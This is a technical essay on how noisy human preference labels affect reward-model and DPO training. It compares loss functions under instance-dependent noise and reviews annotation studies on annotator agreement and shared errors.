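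The same goes for standard DPO, which uses the logistic loss. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives DPO's best reward gap for a single pair as log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that the recorded label favours the first response. If attentive annotators prefer that response 90% of the time and 40% of labels flip, q is 0.58. The best gap falls from 2.20 to 0.32 but keeps the correct sign. The guarantee comes from flip rates below one half, so it applies equally to the logistic and sigmoid losses.

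But reward models can't score pairs freely, so the choice of loss matters again, as it did under uniform noise. Consider three responses to one prompt. A is accurate and short, B is slightly less accurate and long, and C is poor and long. The clean label always marks the better response. Annotators favour length, so they wrongly prefer B to A 45% of the time and C to A 40% of the time. B and C are equally long, and annotators err between them only 5% of the time. The developer collects the same number of labels for each pair.

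The correct order is A, B, C, and the labels favor A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 95%. All three flip rates are therefore below one half. But when all pairs are equally common, the logistic loss orders responses by their total share of wins, which is larger for B than for A. The best-fitting rewards are 1.06 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C, so B wrongly ranks first. The sigmoid loss, summed over the three pairs, approaches its lowest value of 0.90 only as the rewards move far apart in the correct order. It is at least 0.95 for any reward model that scores B as high as A or higher.

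The sigmoid and ramp losses recover the right order for any number of responses, because scaling up the true reward works as it does under uniform noise, however the pairs are weighted. Nishimori and colleagues list instance-dependent noise as future work, but their guarantee of a better policy extends directly to it for these two losses. The extension requires unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any reward to any response, a nonzero chance of each pair of responses appearing, and flip rates below one half for both labels. If the reward model can't set each reward freely, the unequal weights can again change which model minimizes the loss.

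### Bradley-Terry choices as noisy labels

If the clean label always marks the better response, Bradley-Terry choices already contain instance-dependent noise, with a flip rate of σ(−g), where g is the true reward gap. The table gives this rate and the resulting weight, first for Bradley-Terry choices alone and then with 20% of all choices also flipped at random.

| Reward gap | Flip rate | Weight | Flip rate with 20% extra flips | Weight with extra flips |
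|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Every rate in the table is below one half, as is the rate for any gap above zero. The extra flips multiply all the weights by 0.6, so a pair with a gap of 3 counts about nine times as much as a pair with a gap of 0.2, with or without the extra flips. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the extra flips come from causes such as distraction or tampering, and their rate e(x) varies between pairs. A pair's weight is then its Bradley-Terry weight multiplied by 1 − 2e(x).

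*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives a reason to treat these choices as errors. It assumes that each response has a fixed true reward, which an annotator perceives with a personal bias, and that the annotator picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. An error occurs when the biases favour the worse response by more than the true gap. With a standard normal distribution instead, the error rates for the three gaps would be 0.42, 0.16 and 0.001. Both distributions centre on zero, which keeps the error rate below one half, but a bias that most annotators share would move the centre.

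The paper also notes that the same formula follows if the scores are exact and the comparison itself is random, so we cannot tell from choice data that fit the Bradley-Terry model which reading of "clean label" is right. The fixed-label reading that Ghosh and colleagues suggest allows the zero clean error rate that their theorems require, but it also raises the maximum flip rate. A score gap of 0.2 makes the factor 1 / (1 − 2ε_max) about 10, and a gap of 0.02 makes it about 100. Any large preference dataset probably contains pairs that close, so guarantees based on the maximum flip rate are almost useless for it.

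In practice, low weights on near-ties may do little damage. For small gaps, the Bradley-Terry weight is about half the reward gap. If the loss counts misranked pairs, the noisy risk therefore penalizes each mistake roughly in proportion to the true reward lost. A pair with a gap of 0.2 has a weight of 0.10, and a pair with a gap of 1 has a weight of 0.46. A developer who wants a better chatbot, rather than the largest number of correctly ranked pairs, could reasonably choose such weights. The argument does not extend to errors with other causes. If annotators miss a serious mistake in a long technical answer 40% of the time, that pair has a weight of only 0.2, even though ranking it correctly matters a lot.

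### Noise that is highest near ties

Menon and colleagues define a class of noise, called boundary-consistent, that captures the difference between these two situations. It has three conditions. First, there must be a score that ranks examples in the same order as their clean probability of a positive label. Second, the flip rates must be highest where that probability crosses one half, and must not rise as the score moves away from that point in either direction. Third, the flip rate of positive labels minus that of negative labels must not increase with the score, which is always true when the two rates are equal.

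Bradley-Terry errors fit this definition, with the reward gap r(a) − r(b) as the score. The flip rate in the paper's synthetic experiment, 1 / (1 + e^|z|), is the Bradley-Terry error rate for a gap of z. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses a similar rate in a theory of preference training, where the chance of a flip is a logistic function of a sample's distance from the boundary between two clusters. Correctly labelled samples then tend to lie further from the boundary, and the proof can reuse the argument for a constant flip rate by replacing that rate with an upper bound on the noise.

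When flip rates vary but stay below one half, the only guarantee is that the majority label for each pair stays the same. Under boundary-consistent noise, a pair with a higher clean probability of a positive label also has a higher noisy probability. Menon and colleagues prove this and show that it can fail for other noise. In one of their counterexamples, the flip rate is half the clean probability, so a clean probability of 0.75 becomes 0.56 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.52. Both stay above one half, but their order is reversed.

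This property concerns the order of pairs, but a chatbot developer needs the order of responses, which can be wrong even when the property holds. In the earlier example, the noise was uniform and therefore boundary-consistent, yet the logistic loss reversed the top two of the four responses.

Even boundary-consistent noise does not preserve thresholds other than one half. Suppose a developer wants to keep only pairs on which at least 75% of attentive annotators would choose the same response. By a formula from Menon and colleagues, a 75% majority is recorded as 70% if the pair's flip rate is 0.1 and as 55% if it is 0.4. The developer therefore needs to know each pair's flip rate to choose the right cutoff.

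Their experiments suggest how mild this kind of noise can be. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, after removing the most ambiguous images, and flipped labels more often near the boundary between the digits. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary least squares with a small weight penalty classified 94.5% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.6% at 39% flips and 68.7% at 45%. The Isotron, an algorithm that fits a linear score and an arbitrary increasing curve from scores to probabilities, reached 95.7%, 87.7% and 80.9% at the same three flip rates. Neither method uses a symmetric loss.

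## Where the guarantee fails

The results so far require four conditions: flip rates below one half, equal flip rates for both labels of a pair, a model class that can fit the majority labels, and enough data. Real annotation can break each of these conditions. Of the resulting problems, a symmetric loss helps only with a limited model class, and only if the rewards can grow large.

### Flip rates above one half

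Suppose 70% of annotators miss the factual error in a fluent answer and prefer it to a correct one. The clean label always marks the correct answer, so the flip rate ε is 0.7 and the pair's weight in the noisy risk, 1 − 2ε, is −0.4. Under the sigmoid loss, a reward model that scores the correct answer far above the other has an expected loss of 0.7 on this pair, while one that scores it far below has an expected loss of 0.3. Training therefore moves towards the wrong ranking. The logistic loss also favours the wrong ranking, since the reward gap that minimises it for this pair is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85.

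No other loss can fix this, because the same labels would arise if the fluent answer really were better and 30% of annotators got it wrong. An algorithm that uses only the labels returns the same reward model in both cases, so that model must be wrong in one of them.

Such pairs do more damage when the model can distinguish them from the others. Suppose the flip rate is 0.7 on 20% of pairs and 0.1 on the rest. A simple reward model that treats both groups alike responds only to the average flip rate of 0.22 and ranks every pair correctly. A more flexible model learns to prefer the fluent but mistaken responses in the first group, so it misranks 20% of all pairs.

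Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. The flexible model agrees with 86% of those labels and the simple one with 78%, so a developer who selects for agreement would choose the worse model. Flexibility protects against uneven noise when all flip rates are below one half, but here it lets the model learn the annotators' mistakes.

### Two flip rates for one pair

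If the clean label is a random draw and the two labels of a pair are flipped at different rates, the flips can make the less likely label the more common one, even when both rates are below one half.

Take a short response and a long one, and suppose attentive annotators prefer the short one 60% of the time. A habit of favouring length flips 40% of those choices, but only 10% of the choices for the long response. The short response then wins

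0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40

of the recorded comparisons. A formula from Menon and colleagues shows why. If p is the clean probability that the short response wins, ε₁ the flip rate for those choices and ε₂ the flip rate for the opposite ones, the recorded probability differs from one half by

(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)(p − ½) + (ε₂ − ε₁)/2.

The first term is the original preference, shrunk by the noise. The second is a constant push towards the response that annotators favour by mistake, and it is zero when the two rates are equal. In the example, the terms are 0.05 and −0.15.

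With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the labels favour the long response whenever a majority of attentive annotators, but fewer than 80%, prefer the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, so the labels favour the wrong response whenever the short response is better by less than that. With rates of 0.49 and 0, any majority for the short response below 98% reverses. Randomising the order of the responses does not help, because the bias depends on length, not position.

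Unequal rates can also change the order of pairs, even when the noise is concentrated near ties or on one side of them. In a counterexample by Menon and colleagues, positive labels never flip, and negative labels flip at a constant rate only if the clean probability of a positive label is at most one half. At a rate of 0.4, a clean probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, while a clean probability of 0.60 stays the same. The first response now appears to be more strongly preferred in the first pair than in the second, although most attentive annotators would choose the second response in the first pair.

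### A limit that more data cannot remove

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, use this kind of ambiguity to derive a lower bound on the excess error of any method trained only on noisy labels. They assume that each example's two flip rates sum to at most ρ, a number below 1. For any such method and any sample size, there is a problem on which the expected error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at least ρ/16.

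The proof uses three inputs, which can be read as preference pairs. Attentive annotators all agree on two of the pairs and disagree on the third. With ρ = 0.5, there are two possible worlds: in one, two thirds of attentive annotators prefer the first response of the disputed pair, and in the other, one third do. In each world, noise flips a quarter of the majority's choices on that pair and none of the minority's. This reduces the majority's share from 2/3 to 1/2, so the recorded labels split evenly in both worlds. The labels for the other two pairs also look the same in both, so the algorithm can only guess which response in the disputed pair is better.

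For ρ = 0.5, the bound on excess error is about 3%. The constant is conservative because the disputed pair makes up only part of the data in the proof. If it made up nearly all of the data, the excess error from guessing would be about 17%.

The two unanimous pairs are included to show that measuring the flip rate on easy examples does not solve the problem. Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate for an example whose clean label is certain applies to every other example with that label. When rates vary between examples, the rate for an easy pair cannot be used to infer the rate for a disputed one.

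Im and Grigas also prove an upper bound. For the sigmoid loss or a count of errors, minimising the ordinary loss on noisy labels gives an excess risk of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. They conclude that plain risk minimisation is optimal without further assumptions, and that more sophisticated corrections are unnecessary. This is true only of how the error scales with ρ. The two bounds differ by a factor of 48, so one method could still perform much better than another. At ρ = 0.5 the upper bound is 1.5, which is more than the largest possible loss.

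The lower bound also describes a worst case. Its construction works only if the two labels of a pair flip at different rates, in exactly the proportion that hides the majority preference. The construction is impossible when the two rates are equal and below one half.

### Why a reward model is a restricted class

Suppose now that the clean label is fixed and every flip rate is below one half. A reward model can still fail to recover the correct majorities, because it scores a pair by r(a) − r(b). Three responses form three pairs, but

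r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)],

so once two of the differences are set, the third follows. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and only n − 1 free differences. The nine-response rankings used for InstructGPT give 36 pairs and 8 free differences.

The earlier example of three responses, in which annotators favour length, shows how the guarantee can fail. The correct order is A, B, C, but B and C are longer than A. The flip rates are 0.45 for A–B, 0.40 for A–C and 0.05 for B–C, and all three pairs are equally common.

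The weights 1 − 2ε are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Under the unhinged loss, 1 − z, minimising the noisy risk means maximising

0.1 [r(A) − r(B)] + 0.2 [r(A) − r(C)] + 0.9 [r(B) − r(C)] = 0.3 r(A) + 0.8 r(B) − 1.1 r(C).

This loss needs a cap on rewards. If the cap applies to the sum of their squares, as with a penalty on large weights, the best rewards for A, B and C are proportional to the coefficients 0.3, 0.8 and −1.1. B then gets a higher reward than A, although the labels favour A over both B and C, because B beats C in 95% of comparisons and A beats C in only 60%.

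The order reverses only because the flip rates differ between pairs. If all three pairs had the same flip rate, the coefficients would be proportional to 2, 0 and −2, and the order would stay correct at any rate below one half.

In an appendix, Menon and colleagues discuss restricted classes, using the unhinged loss with scores that are linear in a set of features. They show that the factor 1 − 2ε(x) enters the formula for the best weights, so the noisy and clean solutions generally differ. They still expect the scores to have the correct sign, because if examples had no features in common, each example's score would depend only on its own labels, and multiplying it by a positive factor would not change its sign.

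Preference pairs share features, since A–B and B–C both contain B. In the three-response example, the score for A–B is the sum of 2 × 0.1 from its own labels, 0.2 from A–C and −0.9 from B–C. The total is −0.5, which has the wrong sign because the evidence from B–C, a reliable pair, outweighs the correct but weak majority in the noisy labels for A–B.

### How large the rewards have to be

The sigmoid loss can avoid this problem because it flattens out. Once B is well ahead of C, widening the gap barely lowers the loss, and the small weight on A–B starts to matter. The steepness theorem of Ghosh and colleagues guarantees that the correct order has the lowest loss once the rewards are scaled up far enough.

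The table compares rewards in the correct order with rewards proportional to the unhinged solution. Both sets have the same sum of squares at each s. Each entry is the weighted sum of the sigmoid losses of the three pairs.

| Rewards of A, B and C | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s × (1, 0, −1), correct order | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| s × (0.30, 0.81, −1.12), B first | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.093 |

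At s = 1, the wrong order has the lower loss. Its margins are −0.51 for A–B, 1.42 for A–C and 1.93 for B–C, and the large margin on B–C reduces the loss by more than the mistake on A–B increases it. At s = 5, both reward models have almost no loss on B–C. The mistake on A–B adds 0.093 to the loss, so the correct order has a clearly lower loss.

Comparing only these two candidates overstates the required scale. Among all rewards with the same sum of squares, the best model ranks B first when s is below about 1.4 and A first when s is above that. At the threshold, A and B tie, and both score about 2.5 above C.

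Training can take longer to reach the correct order than this threshold suggests. If gradient descent starts from equal rewards and takes very small steps on the expected sigmoid loss, B immediately scores above A. B's lead grows to about 0.44 and then shrinks, and A overtakes B only when B scores about 3.6 above C. A developer who stops training before that point gets the wrong order, even though the order is correct at the loss's minimum.

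In practice, the length of training and the length of responses may limit the scale. In a test on images of digits, Nishimori and colleagues clipped the reward model's outputs to between −20 and 20, which leaves more than enough room, and trained for 100 epochs. Their language-model runs had no such clipping but were much shorter, with one pass over 20,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 625 updates. At their β of 0.1, a long response can reach a margin of 3.6 through a modest change at each token, but for a 30-token answer the odds would have to more than triple at every token. Short answers are therefore less likely to reach the scale at which the sigmoid loss corrects such errors.

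*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses short training, assuming that it stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Developers often stop training this early to avoid overfitting. The proof bounds how far the model's decision boundary can turn away from the direction of the first gradient step.

That first step has the same direction for every loss with a downward slope at zero, and only its length differs. Each pair contributes in proportion to 1 − 2ε, and all smooth losses are almost straight lines near zero, so with short training the sigmoid and logistic losses behave like the unhinged loss. In the three-response example, all three losses start by moving the rewards in the direction (0.3, 0.8, −1.1).

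Large rewards also cannot help when no model in the class ranks every pair correctly. Suppose a small reward model can learn to recognise rudeness or to check derivations, but not both. Rudeness decides 10% of pairs, with a flip rate of 5%, and derivations decide 30%, with a flip rate of 40%. The remaining 60% are easy. The model guesses on the kind it has not learned and gets half of those pairs wrong.

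Learning to check derivations leaves 5% of all pairs misranked, and learning to recognise rudeness leaves 15%. But the noisy risk multiplies these figures by the weights of the misranked pairs:

- derivations learned, rudeness missed: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- rudeness learned, derivations missed: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.030

Training therefore selects the model that makes three times as many mistakes. A steeper loss would not change the choice, because the calculation already counts errors, as the sigmoid loss does at an infinite slope. Under uniform noise, training would have selected the better model.

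### Too few labels

All of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a model may misrank pairs with flip rates just below one half, even if it could in principle rank them correctly.

At a flip rate of 5%, a single label is right 95% of the time. Reaching the same reliability by majority vote takes about 65 independent labels at a flip rate of 40%, 270 at 45% and 6,800 at 49%. The number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Developers rarely collect that many labels for one pair, so the reward model has to rely on what it learns from similar pairs.

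Relying on other pairs can help or hurt. In the three-response example, a very steep sigmoid loss amounts to counting disagreements with the labels. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C differ only in the order of A and B, so choosing between them with this loss takes around 270 comparisons of A with B, however often annotators compare either with C. The logistic loss also uses the comparisons with C. This saves data if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, because those comparisons are then informative about the gap between A and B. In this example, the flip rates make them misleading.

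*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* gives a finite-sample guarantee for uniform noise. The guarantee covers the logistic loss used in DPO, the squared loss used in IPO and the hinge loss used in SLiC. More generally, it covers any loss with a negative slope at zero and a bounded second derivative for positive margins. The sigmoid and unhinged losses, which are symmetric, meet these conditions, but the experiments don't include any symmetric loss.

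The theory represents examples as points on a sphere, in two clusters with opposite preferences. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster concentrates around its centre. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin of order

((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of training examples. For loosely concentrated clusters, the required N therefore grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithms. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% multiplies it by 16, and so does making the clusters four times looser.

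Only this scaling is useful, because the formal theorem requires a dataset of more than e^24 examples, or about 26 billion. This follows from two of its conditions, which require the tangent of half the angle between the clusters to exceed √24 and to be at most √(log N), where N is the number of examples.

The experiments are better evidence that separation matters. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour and flipped some labels. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates for a behaviour whose two classes were 18.3 apart in the model's internal representation than for one whose classes were 5.1 apart. The pattern was similar for all three losses.

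The paper also remarks that if each example has its own flip rate, the theorem should still apply with the average rate in place of ε, because the proof needs to control only how many labels are wrong. This is reasonable within the paper's model, where examples scatter evenly around the cluster centres in every direction and no single feature is prominent enough for errors to depend on it, but in real responses length is prominent enough.

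Suppose the better response always has a quality advantage of 1 and is two units longer in half of the pairs and two units shorter in the other half. The flip rate is 0 when it is longer and 0.4 when it is shorter, an average of 0.2. The first gradient step of a linear reward model points in the direction

- quality: (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1)/2 = 0.6
- length: (1 × 2 − 0.2 × 2)/2 = 0.8

When the better response is shorter, the model scores it 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.0 relative to the other, so it misranks half of all pairs, even with unlimited data. With uniform noise at the same average rate, the model would learn 0.6 for quality and 0 for length and rank every pair correctly. The average flip rate therefore poorly predicts how much instance-dependent noise harms the model when training is short.

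### What a misordered reward does to the chatbot

The policy-improvement theorem of Nishimori and colleagues assumes a rank-preserving reward, so it no longer applies once B overtakes A. The chatbot may still improve, because the covariance that measures the gain in true reward can be positive even if some responses are out of order. In an appendix, they describe rank preservation and improvement as equivalent, but they prove only that a correct ranking leads to a better policy.

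Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 3, 2.5 and 0, and let the learned rewards be 0.30, 0.81 and −1.12. The table shows the expected true reward before and after optimising the policy, for two starting policies and two values of β.

| Starting probabilities of A, B and C | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.83 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 80%, 19%, 1% | 2.88 | 2.85 | 2.51 |

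The first policy improves because it often produced C, and the learned reward correctly ranks C last. A correctly ordered reward of 1, 0 and −1 would have done somewhat better, reaching 2.61 at β = 1. The second policy almost never produces C, so the learned reward mainly affects its choice between A and B, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. At β = 0.1, the policy chooses B 97% of the time.

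If the learned reward reverses the whole order, as it can when most flip rates exceed one half, the covariance is negative for every starting policy that gives all responses some probability. Optimisation then always makes the chatbot worse. Partial misorderings are harder to judge, because the same reward model can help a weak chatbot and harm a strong one. As a chatbot improves, it produces fewer obviously bad responses, so the comparisons that matter are increasingly between good ones. If annotators err most often on those comparisons, label noise does more harm as the chatbot improves.

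## What annotation data show about human error

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, with no way to tell whether it is wrong. They therefore cannot show how much the error rate varies between pairs, or whether most annotators get some recognisable kind of pair wrong. The useful evidence comes from a few datasets with several labels per pair and from studies that compare annotators' choices with verified answers.

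### What repeated labels can reveal

Suppose that two annotators label the same pair independently, that the clean label is fixed and marks the better response, and that each annotator errs with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is (1 − ε)² + ε². Rearranging gives

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)².

The right-hand side is the square of 1 − 2ε, the pair's weight under a symmetric loss. If the flip rate varies between pairs, A is the average agreement and the right-hand side becomes the average squared weight. As long as every flip rate is below one half, the average flip rate must then lie between

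½ (1 − √(2A − 1)) and 1 − A.

At the lower end, the noise is uniform. At the upper end, annotators never err on some pairs and guess on all the others.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators read in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, collecting three new labels for each of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic released in 2022. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. When both labels are about equally common, alpha is roughly 2A − 1, where A is the share of pairs on which two annotators agree, so A was about 63%. If errors were independent and no pair's flip rate exceeded one half, the average flip rate was between 25% and 37.5%. The low end requires every pair to have the same flip rate, in which case the theorem for uniform noise applies in full. At the high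 end, annotators guess on three quarters of the pairs, and a reward model can learn only from the remaining quarter.

The third label makes the estimate of A more precise, but it can't distinguish these two cases. All three labels match with probability 1 − 3ε(1 − ε), which averages (3A − 1)/2 over the pairs regardless of how the flip rate varies. Four labels can distinguish the cases, because 21% of pairs would split two against two under uniform noise and 28% if annotators guessed on three quarters of them. Detecting uneven error rates from agreement alone therefore requires at least four labels per pair.

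Three labels are enough to compare annotators if each annotator has a constant error rate. An annotator's weight is 1 minus twice their flip rate. If two different annotators agree at rate A, the product of their weights is 2A − 1. The new labels matched the original HH-RLHF labels 59% of the time, so the product is 0.18. If the new annotators' weight was 0.5, the original annotators had a weight of 0.36 and a flip rate of 32%.

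All of these estimates fail if annotators share their mistakes. Suppose all annotators prefer the same fluent but wrong answers on 30% of pairs and judge the rest correctly. They always agree, so A is 1 and both bounds are zero. Milder cases are just as hard to detect, because replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves A unchanged. In the earlier example with flip rates of 0.7 on a fifth of the pairs and 0.1 on the rest, two annotators agree 77% of the time, the same as if 0.7 were 0.3. A majority vote of nine annotators still picks the wrong response on 90% of the pairs with a flip rate of 0.7.

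Few datasets allow even the calculation for independent errors. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) points out that PRISM, a well-known preference dataset, assigns each conversation to a single participant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Even ten labels give little information about one close pair. At a flip rate of 0.4, the wrong response gets at least six of ten votes 17% of the time.

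### Agreement rates and how researchers measure them

Agreement on raw preference labels is modest. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref, with four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Older figures cited in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) are similar, with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

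Developers of some newer datasets report much higher agreement, largely because of how they select labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports an initial kappa of 0.489. Kappa is another measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and this version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878.

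| Dataset | Pairs | Labels per pair | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, relabelled | 1,000 | 3 | alpha | 0.25 |
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 4 | weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, from ratings | about 12,000 | 3–5 | weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | about 10,000 | 3–5 | weighted kappa | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | 7,118 | 3 kept | weighted kappa | 0.878 |
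| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | 40,476 | 3 kept | weighted kappa | 0.890 |

Keeping only the most similar labels can produce agreement even when annotators are guessing. If five annotators guess between two options, at least three always match, so keeping three matching labels would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the annotators' six-point scale, and the rule removes nothing when an example has only three labels. Still, the filtered figures measure agreement among the remaining labels, not among the annotators.

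Filtering also complicates comparisons between subjects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports filtered kappas of 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English. The first three figures may be nearly equal because annotators with relevant degrees or work experience judge code as reliably as others judge everyday questions, or because the filter removes the pairs that would have shown a difference.

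Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree has a mixed effect when training with a symmetric loss. It removes uninformative pairs with flip rates near one half, but it keeps pairs on which most annotators make the same mistake.

A dataset that forces annotators to choose also contains more apparent errors than one that allows ties, even if the annotators are equally careful. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators gave exactly the same verdict on research ideas only 44% of the time, but contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), specially trained staff and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other did not. If the group that saw a tie had tossed a coin instead, opposite verdicts would have risen to about 17%.

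### Which pairs and annotators are less reliable

If each pair has a fixed clean label, uniform noise produces the same agreement rate in every group of pairs, so any feature of a pair that predicts agreement is evidence of instance-dependent noise. This inference fails if clean labels are random draws, because even attentive annotators then agree less often on pairs whose responses are closer in quality.

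Annotators seem to agree less often when the two options are close. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared corrected versions of faulty sentences. They reached a consensus on 62% of the 50 pairs on which three language models had been unanimous, but on only 38% of the 50 pairs that had split the models. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes one pair of summaries that split its annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous.

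People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their previous choices. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on those marked "much better". Differences in values between people cannot explain these reversals. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that when even qualified evaluators compared complex, high-quality responses, their preferences were inconsistent and sometimes circular, and no reward model can reproduce a circular preference.

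Jha's results appear to contradict this pattern. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of responses, and the two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. But the quality gap between two models is a poor measure of the gap between two particular responses, since a strong model sometimes writes a bad answer. The percentages also depend on how ties were broken, because the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. Where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups' labels differed on only 24% of pairs.

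Programming gives a clearer comparison, because tests can show which of two programs is better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), three developers judged each task. The table shows how often their majority was right. It also gives the individual error rate that would produce this result if the developers erred independently and equally often on every task of that kind.

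| Question | Majority right | Implied individual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | 84.9% | 25% |
| Which is more efficient? | 74.9% | 33% |
| Which is more secure? | 59.7% | 43% |

At these rates, the weight of a comparison falls from 0.51 for correctness to 0.13 for security. If a reward model could reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other, training would therefore favor almost four mistakes about security over one about correctness. The developers' confidence would have been little help in correcting this, because they reported very high confidence more often for security than for efficiency, though they were right less often about security.

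Response length probably affects labeling errors too, because annotators do not read everything. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and recorded which words annotators uncovered with the mouse. Annotators spent noticeable time on only about 55% of the words in the responses. They skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected, so an error in the last paragraph of a long answer is easy to miss. Annotators who agreed with one another had not read more of the text than those who disagreed, as one would expect if people often skip the same passages. The researchers did not test whether annotators missed particular errors, and they left out the longest tenth of the texts.

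Agreement was higher among annotators who reread something and lower among those who went back and forth between the two responses. Developers could record such behaviour as a sign of a noisy label, but the average differences are small. For example, annotators who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed.

Errors also depend on who is labelling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates momentary slips, caused by tiredness or distraction, from lasting differences in expertise or personality. Asking the same person again can reveal a slip, but someone who lacks expertise will probably give the same answer twice. Training helps. In *Play Favorites* (2025), trained in-house annotators matched a more expert team on 91% of ratings for 210 examples. That is much higher than the agreement on HH-RLHF, but both teams followed the same written guidelines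 and rated separate qualities of single responses, which may explain some of the difference.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In an experiment with 50 annotators, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) secretly swapped four of each person's chosen responses. Thirty-nine people noticed none of their swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 went undetected. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. This suggests that annotators would overlook many wrong labels if asked to confirm them, though it does not measure how often the original choices were wrong.

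Position, the standard example of class-conditional noise, has a comparatively small effect. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%, and notes that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. About three quarters of the difference came from pairs with only a slight preference, so even this bias may depend on how close the responses are. De Langis and colleagues placed the responses at random and found no significant position bias. For human annotators, extending the guarantee to class-conditional noise therefore addresses a smaller source of error than differences in content.

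### Errors that most annotators share

Annotators can agree closely with one another but hardly at all with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analysed ratings of summaries by five crowdworkers and a panel of experts. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's overall ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'. The experts also agreed fairly well among themselves, so this correlation should have been much higher if both groups had been measuring the same quality with independent errors. The crowdworkers must have shared either a bias or a different idea of a good summary. Summary length does not explain the result, since it had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings.

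However, groups can disagree even when their members share no bias. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Independent errors at a uniform rate of about 20% would produce roughly as many reversals, because two people sometimes make the same mistake by chance. The result still shows that agreement between two annotators is weak evidence that a label is correct.

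The security comparisons are equally ambiguous. The majority verdict of the three developers was wrong on about 40% of these tasks. Each developer may have erred independently 43% of the time on every task, or all three may have always chosen correctly on 60% of the tasks and always missed the same vulnerability on the rest. A symmetric loss would still work in the first case, given enough data. In the second, the flip rate is far above one half on 40% of the tasks, and training would teach the reward model to prefer the less secure program on them. The share of unanimous verdicts would distinguish the two cases, because the developers would all agree on only about 26% of tasks in the first and on every task in the second.

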